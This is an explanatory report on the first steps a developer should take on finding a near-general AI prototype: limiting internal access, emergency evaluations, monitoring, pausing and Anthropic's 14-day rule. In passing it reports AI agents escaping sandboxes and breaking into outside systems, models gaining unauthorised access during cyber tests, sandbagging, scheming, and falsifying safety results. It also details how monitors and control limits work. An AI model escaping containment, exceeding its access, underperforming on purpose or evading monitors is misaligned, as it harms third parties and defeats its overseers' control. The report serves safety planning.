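# What an AI developer should do first when it holds a near-general AI prototype

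## What a near-general prototype is and what its developer must decide

A near-general prototype is an unreleased AI model that can do most intellectual work at or near the level of a human expert, and whose weaknesses its developer has not yet worked out. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train new models every few months, and they can usually guess roughly how good the next will be from the trend of earlier ones. Sometimes a model turns out far better than they guessed. A gain well above the trend is called a capability jump, and a developer that finds one has to decide quickly who may go on using the model, what to test, whether to keep training, how to guard against theft and whom to tell.

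Something close to this happened in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that, days after releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Such a proof is evidence of one very unusual ability, but in the first days after training, the developer may not know whether the model could also plan a clinical trial or run a company's accounts.

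A near-general prototype falls just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which organizations define differently. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests, defines it as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. A model could meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. The developer doesn't need to choose between them, because a model that is close to AGI already raises most of the same problems.

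### Test scores and useful ability

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it is usually where a jump in capability first shows. Scores can rise very fast. ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% by early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

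Those figures come from the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a setup that also preserved the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings of this kind but not the model itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through tools, prompts or further training. A lab that has just improved its elicitation can mistake the higher score for a jump in capability. It is worse to miss a real jump because the new model was tested in a poor setup.

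A high score can also come from a system that nobody would call general. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry in that year's competition, from the team Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with software that runs offline. The competition and the public leaderboard may not be strictly comparable, but the entry shows how far a system built for one test can get. ARC Prize itself cautions that beating the test does not prove a system is AGI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

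The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) comes closer to measuring useful ability. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Some of that gap may reflect a difference between product lines rather than seven weeks of progress, since Anthropic already had Fable 5.1 in early September. Even so, a developer that had planned around the 21% would have had to discard its plans before the end of the year.

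The same announcement reported about 21% for GPT-6 Astra too, so one model could nearly finish ARC-AGI-3 in a favourable setup and still fail about four in five freelance jobs. For a developer in its first week with a new model, the jobs are the better guide to whether it holds a near-general prototype, though they take longer to grade. A test on which the previous model already scored close to 100% is useless for detecting a jump, because the score can barely rise.

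### What the developer holds

Developers train such a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data. This stage is the most expensive and time-consuming, and it gives the model its basic abilities, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program or answering a hard question. Either stage can produce a jump in the model's abilities, and a developer can stop one while continuing the other.

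This training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief would still need chips to run it, but would avoid the cost of developing it, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts at several billion dollars for a leading model.

Inference is running a trained model to get output from it. On its own, a model answers questions or summarises documents. Developers wrap it in an agent harness, software that breaks a large project into tasks and gives them to the model one at a time, often with access to files, code and the internet. Much of what a prototype can do, helpful or harmful, depends on that access, and the developer can remove it without changing the weights.

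A developer's own staff and systems start using a new model well before release. This internal deployment matters more than it used to because staff most want help with AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI models do the research that produces more capable models, which then do the same. This is not yet fully happening. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released with that rating, according to the system card discussed in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A near-general prototype would presumably be at least as good at research as a released model, so routine internal use could shorten the time to the next jump in capability.

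### Four dangers and five steps

The first danger is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. Small cases already exist. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei took this as a warning and argued that sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could, within six to twelve months, create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and Amodei both sells the technology and wants it regulated.

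Someone may also steal the model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away any restraints the developer put in.

Another danger is that a rival builds a similar system with less care. This is hard to weigh because each lab tends to see itself as the careful one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Governments make the same argument about each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

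Finally, the few people who hold the unreleased model may misuse it, and outsiders may not know that it exists. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of two major risks, along with loss of control. The list omits misuse by customers only because the model has no customers yet.

A developer in this position can take five steps at once or nearly so:

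1. Restricting internal use limits what the model can reach if it acts against its developer, and how many insiders could misuse it.
2. Running emergency evaluations shows how much reason the developer has to fear the model itself.
3. Halting further scaling, meaning more training or a larger successor, keeps a stronger model with the same unknown flaws from arriving.
4. Protecting the weights makes theft harder.
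5. Notifying governments brings in the parties that could restrain a careless rival, and lets outsiders watch the few who hold the model.

None of these has to be permanent. To lift a restriction, a developer can write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a given activity is safe enough to go ahead. But the steps conflict with each other. Four of them act inside the company, only notification affects the rival, and a halt makes the rival problem worse.

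### Karnofsky's Magma

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through this conflict in 2022 using a fictional company called Magma. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can develop transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It would train the system largely by rewarding behaviour that looks good to human supervisors. A model trained this way may learn to look good to them while pursuing something else.

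Karnofsky describes two risks. Action risk comes from building or using the model, because Magma may unwittingly train a system that seizes control once it finds a way. Inaction risk is the danger that a less careful developer goes ahead if Magma holds back. He concludes that Magma should try to lower the odds that someone else causes a catastrophe while avoiding one from its own systems.

Before Magma has a powerful model that it can trust, its central task is alignment, which means getting the model to do what its developers intend. Karnofsky thinks Magma also needs internal security, because outsiders may steal the weights and the model itself may exploit security holes from within. Magma should also seek deals with other AI companies, up to mergers or shares in each other's success, so that all of them feel less pressure to race. He expects such deals to become easier once Magma is visibly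 ahead. Magma should also produce what he calls public goods, such as evidence of how large the risk is and methods that even an incautious developer could copy. It would have to be selective about what it shares, because much of what helps a rival make a safe model also helps it make a powerful one.

He also imagines a monitoring body, which could be anything from a nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. It would track dangerous projects and press for them to be corrected or shut down. Once Magma has a powerful and trustworthy model, Magma and the monitoring body would use it to find and patch security holes, detect misaligned systems and improve alignment methods for everyone. If unsafe projects elsewhere still threatened harm that nobody could contain, governments might have to clamp down on AI development.

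The case for Magma going ahead depends heavily on that later stage. Being first lowers inaction risk only if Magma ends up with a model it can trust and then uses it to protect others. A lab that reaches the frontier first with a model it cannot trust has taken on the action risk for little benefit.

Two of Karnofsky's assumptions do not fully fit a developer that holds a near-general prototype. He assumes that Magma has not yet built its transformative system, but this developer already has a finished set of weights to lose. He also assumes that Magma and the monitoring body are both good actors, which he calls a relatively rosy setup, so he says little about misuse by Magma's own leaders. The five steps also include nothing like his deals with competitors, perhaps because, as Amodei has said, some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government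 support.

A short pause can lower the total risk of disaster even when stopping indefinitely would raise it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley imagined a developer that sees an 80% chance of things going right if it moves quickly itself, and 60% if a competitor does. If that developer alone stops for good, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 40%. Suppose instead that a pause would cut the developer's own risk from 20% to 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and let *r* be the chance that the competitor reaches general AI during the pause. The total risk with a pause is 0.4*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), which stays below 20% as long as *r* is less than one third. How long the developer can pause therefore depends on how far behind the competitor is.

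### How much time a lead buys

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. Karnofsky gave Magma more than six months but less than two years before there was much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. Amodei described shorter leads in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he explained a six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. He wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

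By Amodei's figures, the lead over Chinese developers is at the bottom of Karnofsky's range, and the lead over the nearest US rival is below it. Which lead matters depends on who is slowing down. A lab that pauses alone uses up its lead over the nearest US rival, while US labs that all pause together use up their lead over China. Amodei was referring to the lead over China when he wrote in September that it limits how far democracies can slow down, a line quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

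Other estimates of the gap between US and Chinese labs are similar. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put it at several months or more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates 6 to 7 months, and says it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese labs could not learn from American ones. They do this partly by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, and partly by copying techniques that US labs have already shown to work. On this view, a lead shrinks more slowly when the leader keeps its best model to itself, because followers have less to learn from. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer.

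All of these numbers are uncertain for a developer with a new prototype, because it knows its own unreleased model but can only guess at its rivals'. A capability jump might have added months to its lead, or a competitor might have made the same jump two weeks earlier. Theft is the only event that could eliminate the whole lead overnight.

A hypothetical lab illustrates the trade-offs. It has just found that its newest model is a near-general prototype. It leads its nearest US rival by 4 months and the best Chinese developer by 9 months, so a six-week halt would use up about a third of the first lead and a sixth of the second. The model's weights total 4 terabytes and would fit on a single portable drive. About 2,000 staff have access to the model, and many have presumably begun to rely on it for their daily work. The lab is about to start training a larger successor.

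## Restricting who and what may use the model

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. The agents that compromised Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Within days of training a new model, staff may give it source code, passwords for internal systems and research problems to work on. If it then misbehaves, it does so on the developer's most sensitive machines.

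By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its repositories, up from less than 10% before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, but a model that writes most of a company's code could put a flaw into most of its systems.

A growing part of this work is AI research. According to an Anthropic index cited by Tech Trenches, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR gave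 a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that is roughly right, restricting internal use also slows development of the next model, which is one purpose of the restriction and also its main drawback.

### Why release is too late a point for limits

AI companies' early safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) lists three dangers that don't depend on release: theft, misuse by employees, and misaligned agents, which might sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company or win over human supporters. A test just before release comes too late for all of these. Stopping internal use ends the danger of misuse by employees, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them.

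METR demanded that developers at least test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. A developer that finds a capability jump after 2,000 people have started using the model is too late to do this. It has to withdraw the model, test it and then widen access again.

In April 2025, Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper concentrates on two risks. The first is loss of control. A company might unknowingly hand its AI research to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the model could gather access and computing power in the course of its normal work. The second is that a company whose models speed up its own research could, unnoticed by outsiders, build up enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions.

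They expect competition to make both risks worse. A company that automates its AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive labour, gets further ahead and may then release less to keep its lead.

Apollo proposes five remedies. A company would test for scheming before internal use begins and set up controls to contain it. It would write rules on who may use the model and under what conditions, with access based on need and possibly security clearance. A new board and a new team would oversee internal deployment. The company would tell cleared staff and government agencies what the model can do and how it is safeguarded, and it would agree emergency plans with governments. Apollo took some of this from industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where limits on internal access are already common. Access levels are the quickest part to adopt, because a developer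 can change permissions in an afternoon, while setting up a competent oversight board takes longer.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, arrived at a shorter list after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They recommend four safeguards:

1. People at the company thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and how it assures their safety, even when AI does much of that work.
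2. The company can detect internal agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
3. The company quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that come out of AI-accelerated research.
4. Its security is good enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

The safeguards on understanding and on computing power should be in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when going without AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic may be near or past that point. The safeguards on disclosure and theft should be ready before agents can improve to catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, and with little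 computing power or human help.

By one estimate, most such practices take more than two years to prepare. A developer that starts preparing only when it discovers a near-general prototype will have to rely on cruder measures at first, the quickest of which is removing access.

### People and automated systems

The simplest restriction is to let fewer people use the model. That means fewer insiders who could misuse it, fewer passwords for an intruder to steal and fewer people whom a misaligned model could manipulate.

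The hypothetical lab closes all 2,000 staff accounts, then restores access for 60 named people: 25 who run evaluations, 15 security engineers, 15 alignment researchers and 5 who keep the model running. Each has an individual login, so the logs record who made each request. Access expires after two weeks unless a manager outside the group renews it.

The lab also has to look for software that calls the model automatically. Suppose it finds 300 automated jobs that use the prototype to review code, filter training data or sort error reports. If it revokes access for 1,940 people but leaves those jobs running, the model will still have much of its influence on the company's systems. For this reason, Apollo's report counts AI systems as well as employees as possible holders of privileged access.

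The other 1,940 people go back to the previous model. They still have AI help, so the company loses much less than it would by laying off half its engineers. After a capability jump, though, the gap between the two models is bigger than usual, and staff will notice it. Some will probably ask a friend in the group with access to run a job for them. Someone who reads the logs can catch this.

Restricting the model to a small group gives 60 people sole use of something very powerful, which raises a smaller version of Apollo's worry about hidden power. That is a good reason for someone outside the group, and preferably outside the company, to read the logs too.

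### Tools and networks

A model without tools can act only through a person, which removes much of the danger from the model itself. It is also less useful to an insider who wants to attack something.

In the summer of 2026, right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a narrower way to run code. Its engineers then reviewed the paused work item by item, letting some of it resume under the new controls and changing the rest before it resumed.

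A second reason for limits came on August 7, when OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing every internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

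OpenAI runs model-written code in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the code should not be able to affect anything else. As a second layer of isolation, it designed the network so that breaking into one workload would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

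This stops a lot of useful work, including coding agents' direct work on the company's main repositories and research that needs live web pages. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The hypothetical lab could let its 60 users question the model without tools on the first day and add isolated environments as its engineers finish them. Until then it will learn little about how the model behaves as an agent, because testing that requires tools.

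### Tasks

A developer can also list what the model may work on. The most important task to rule out is capability research, meaning work intended to make future models more powerful. If the prototype has a hidden flaw and helps build its successor, it may pass the flaw on before anyone finds it. Clymer and colleagues describe how a misaligned model that generates training data could embed dangerous knowledge or goals in the models trained on that data.

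The lab's 60 users would therefore test the prototype, study its behaviour and use it to look for security holes, but would not ask it to design training methods or write training data. This rules out the work staff probably most want it for. A limit on uses is also harder to enforce than a list of approved users. A faster program for running experiments would help both a safety researcher and a team training a larger model, and the request would look the same from either.

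### Copies and running time

Since a model is a file, a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies. A cap on copies limits how much an insider or a misaligned agent can do before anyone reacts. It also makes unauthorised internal deployment easier to detect. Clymer and colleagues worry that agents could take computing power meant for experiments and use it for their own purposes. If the lab allows 200 copies and its logs show 230, it has to account for the other 30.

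The cap rules out high-volume work, such as reviewing the company's whole codebase at once or producing large amounts of text for training. It also slows evaluations, which often repeat the same task many times to get a reliable score.

A limit on running time cuts long projects into shorter pieces. An agent that works for days can carry out a plan with many steps, and a reviewer who sees only the finished product may miss what happened along the way. If every run stops after four hours, a person can check the work before starting the next one. The agent usually leaves notes for the next run, and the reviewer has to read those too, or the limit will only interrupt the project without anyone supervising it. The limit makes large engineering jobs slow and awkward, although a near-general prototype is most valuable for those jobs. The lab will also need exceptions for evaluations of how well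 the model handles long projects.

The two limits and the speed of human response together determine how much work a faulty model can do before people stop it. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, its teams should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If both steps take the full time, an agent can keep working for an hour. One copy can do little in an hour, but 200 copies with the same problem would do 200 hours of work. That equals five weeks of work for one person, and probably more because models work faster than people.

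### Monitoring and staged reviews

Monitoring lets a developer restore tools and tasks without fully trusting the model. OpenAI's system has several stages. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity for every token, the small unit of text a model produces. When they flag something, automated investigators that use more compute examine what the agent did with its tools, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on internal coding agents, long sessions and frontier RL training, but now requires it for all use of Astra with tools.

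OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. Suppose the hypothetical lab uses 10,000 chips to serve the prototype to its 2,000 users. Monitoring all of that use would take about 2,000 more chips. With 60 users and a cap on copies, the lab might need 500 chips for the model and 100 for the monitors. Monitoring therefore takes much less compute if the lab has already cut access, and the lab can decide later whether adding each group of users is worth the extra monitoring. Monitors can miss problems and can detect them only after they have begun, so they don't replace limits on what an agent can reach.

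OpenAI also ties its limits to a model's stage of development. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area. A model with "Critical" ability needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. In November 2026 OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. These reviews give the company fixed points at which it can stop a model. They are weaker if researchers already run powerful agents freely during the research stage, and OpenAI had to pause work on its research clusters after the Hugging Face incident.

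### The 14-day rule and the proposed legal wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day restriction on how it uses each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities. For the first 14 days after training, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It will still use the model for safety and security work during that period, once it has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model's properties.

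Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic calls this an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The company may lengthen the wait over time. It also decides which models advance the frontier, which leaves the rule some room for interpretation. The wait starts only after training, so the wording does not clearly cover an unfinished model that is already good enough to help with research.

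Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the law would exempt safety work and cover only frontier companies. Those companies would have to assess risks whenever they began using a new frontier model internally, and regulators could block internal use that put the public at unacceptable risk.

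Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs some of the neutrons that would otherwise split more atoms and so keeps the chain reaction steady. In an AI company, the chain reaction is recursive self-improvement, and a wait slows each round without stopping the process. Amodei notes that Anthropic has for years used AI for modest improvements, such as making its chips' calculations more efficient. He does not want to ban those, only to prevent the extreme case in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on the next generation at once.

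Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to CNA. Neither CNA nor The Straits Times names the model or says how long the delay lasted. The word "full" suggests that some staff could use the model earlier, which would make this the closest public example of limiting access to a small group, as the hypothetical lab does.

### Objections to the wait

Many critics think the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a system that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Häggström also objects to Amodei making the longer wait conditional on competitors doing the same, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its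 rivals do.

Adding up the waits probably overstates their effect, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model in the meantime. Two estimates account for this, both using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The other is in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which estimates the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

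| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. The two sets of figures agree well, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model of progress. Lifland describes his results as the middle of a very wide range, and he generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. In practice, a company could argue that many of its improvements are too small to count.

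Keeping a near-general prototype out of research should delay a lab's work more than usual. The delay is short in these estimates because the previous model is only slightly worse than the new one, but after a capability jump it is much worse. For the hypothetical lab, a single 60-day wait would use up at most half of its 4-month lead over its nearest US rival, and less if the previous model is still useful for research. A law that imposed the same wait on both companies would leave that lead roughly unchanged.

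Verification is another problem. Tech Trenches points out that nothing in Amodei's essay commits anyone to check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge this, and writes that such evaluators have already begun work inside the company. thezvi doubts that they get the full access Anthropic promised, partly because AI companies have intellectual property to protect. A log that evaluators could inspect without a manager's approval would answer much of the objection, and would be easier to keep for 60 named users than for 2,000.

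Tech Trenches also thinks the proposed law would favour large companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public and has the money for testing, evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days, while a challenger would have to meet the same requirements with a fraction of that money. Exempting companies below the frontier helps small ones, but not a company about to catch up. This objection has some force against the proposed law but almost none against a developer that chooses to wait, since its competitors can only gain from that.

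### The exemption for safety work

The exemption lets a developer use its best model on the problem it most needs to solve. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon. When it moved paused research into its new secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first.

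Nobody yet knows whether the prototype is trustworthy, and an untrustworthy model could do the most lasting damage in safety research. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could falsify the results of safety experiments or put bugs into the code that runs them. If the developer uses it to judge other models, it could fail to report their harmful behaviour. They conclude that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

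Whether a task belongs in the exemption should therefore depend on how well people can check the result. An engineer can reproduce and fix a security hole that the prototype reports, but a claim that a training method has removed a dangerous tendency may be very hard to check without relying on the prototype again. Even in security work, older models and human engineers have to keep searching too, because the prototype can report thousands of real holes and leave one out.

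The hypothetical lab could let the prototype look for bugs, propose experiments and criticise the lab's plans. It would not let the prototype grade its own evaluations, change the monitoring software or produce training data for its successor, even if someone called the work safety research. Anthropic's requirement to confirm that a model is safe before using it internally would help. In the first two weeks, though, that confirmation would rest on hurried tests of a model its developer barely knows.

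Capability research can also be labeled as alignment work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model a better researcher. A developer under competitive pressure will be tempted to classify such projects as exempt from the restrictions, so an outsider should decide the borderline cases.

### Keeping strong models internal

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use only, according to a report by Mills that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The report shows that the debate was serious, but not how many employees took each side.

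A developer has good reasons to hold a model back. Without access to the model, criminals cannot misuse it and competitors cannot train their own models on its output. The developer can still release the model later, but it cannot undo harm that customers have already done with it.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. METR's three dangers support this, since theft, misuse by employees and misaligned agents all remain when a company cancels a release. If the hypothetical lab decided never to sell its prototype, the same 2,000 people and 300 automated jobs would still use it.

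Keeping a model internal for years could even make matters worse. The company would earn nothing from it directly and would have a strong reason to use it for research, which is how Apollo expects one company to pull away from the rest. Customers and independent researchers could not find its faults. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which the model stays inside the company and outsiders get limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use would still carry risks. Under that compromise, the company would still need the limits on people, tools, tasks and copies for as long as it kept the model.

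## Running emergency evaluations

Once the hypothetical lab has limited access to 60 people, it can start evaluating the prototype. Its 25 evaluators have four questions to answer and can't answer them all at once.

The most urgent question is whether the model can speed up AI research. Staff will want to use it for that straight away, and if it works, an even stronger model could arrive before the lab has finished testing this one. The evaluators also need to know early whether it can carry out serious cyberattacks, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to escape the lab's own. Help with making biological weapons could kill more people than a cyberattack, but testing for it is a little less urgent while only 60 known people can use the model. It becomes urgent before the lab widens access, or immediately if someone steals the weights.

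The evaluators must also find out whether the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions. This question comes last only because it takes longest to answer. Its tests should start on the first day, since a deceptive model could do badly on purpose in all the other tests.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists much the same categories: AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical capabilities. "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" ability could open unprecedented new ones. In biology, that is roughly the difference between helping someone make a known pathogen and helping them design a new one. OpenAI was still developing tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), among other subjects.

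### Testing in phases

Testing a powerful model can itself cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the agents that compromised Hugging Face were working on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that they got out of their sandbox through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

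Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on the open internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, which is standard in such tests.

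Phased testing reduces this risk by starting with narrow tasks and few tools. In the first phase, the prototype might answer a few hundred hard multiple-choice questions, with software restricting its output to A, B, C or D. It has almost no way to affect anything, but a score far above the previous model's would show a jump in capability. In the next phase it writes short answers, and after that it writes code that runs on an isolated machine without a network. Tools, long tasks and any internet access come last, under monitoring.

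Between phases, the evaluators decide whether the next environment could contain a model as capable as the one they just measured. For example, they could show the prototype the sandbox's source code as plain text and ask it to look for flaws. If it finds a serious one, they should fix it before running the prototype inside the sandbox.

The early phases take little work, since most labs already have suitable tests and only need to reorder them. The later ones can take much more, because engineers need weeks to build strong isolation. Phased testing also works badly against a model that deliberately underperforms, since it would look weak in the early phases and get access to the later ones. A low score in the first phase therefore doesn't justify relaxing the isolation in the next.

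Small choices in a test's design can also change the score. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that results can change with the order of the answer options or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended. The evaluators should therefore give the previous model exactly the same test on the same day and look mainly at the difference in scores. Ryan also reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of its evaluations with internet access. This is safer, but the company learns less about what its models do online.

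### A day, a week and a month

| Time | Tests the lab can run | What it can learn | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Multiple-choice questions, short answers, small coding tasks without a network | Whether there is a jump, and in which subjects | What the model can do with tools; how it behaves in long tasks |
| One week | Agent tasks in sandboxes, research problems that take several days, first attempts by security experts | Whether the most dangerous abilities are plausible; common kinds of misbehaviour | How much faster the whole company could work; rare misbehaviour |
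| One month | Expert-led attacks on well-defended software, trials of staff productivity, a first outside review | Whether the model crosses a defined threshold; a rough estimate of the speed-up | Rare or hidden misbehaviour; how far the model would help a novice in a biology laboratory |

A lab can keep to this schedule only if the tests already exist. Automated tests fill most of the first day, and experts then need the following weeks to check that they measured the right thing. OpenAI also combines automated tests with expert checks. A group of its internal safety leaders reviews the findings and the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

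Biology takes the longest to evaluate. Experts can grade the prototype's written advice on laboratory methods within days, but testing whether a novice could follow it requires a controlled trial in a real laboratory, which takes months. For the first month, the developer has to assume that good written advice would help somebody.

### Measuring help with AI research

Tom Davidson proposed a threshold for dangerous research ability in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a note from the research group Forethought, which describes it as rough. He regards AI as very dangerous once it could make software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress means getting more ability from the same computing power through better algorithms, data and ways of using a model.

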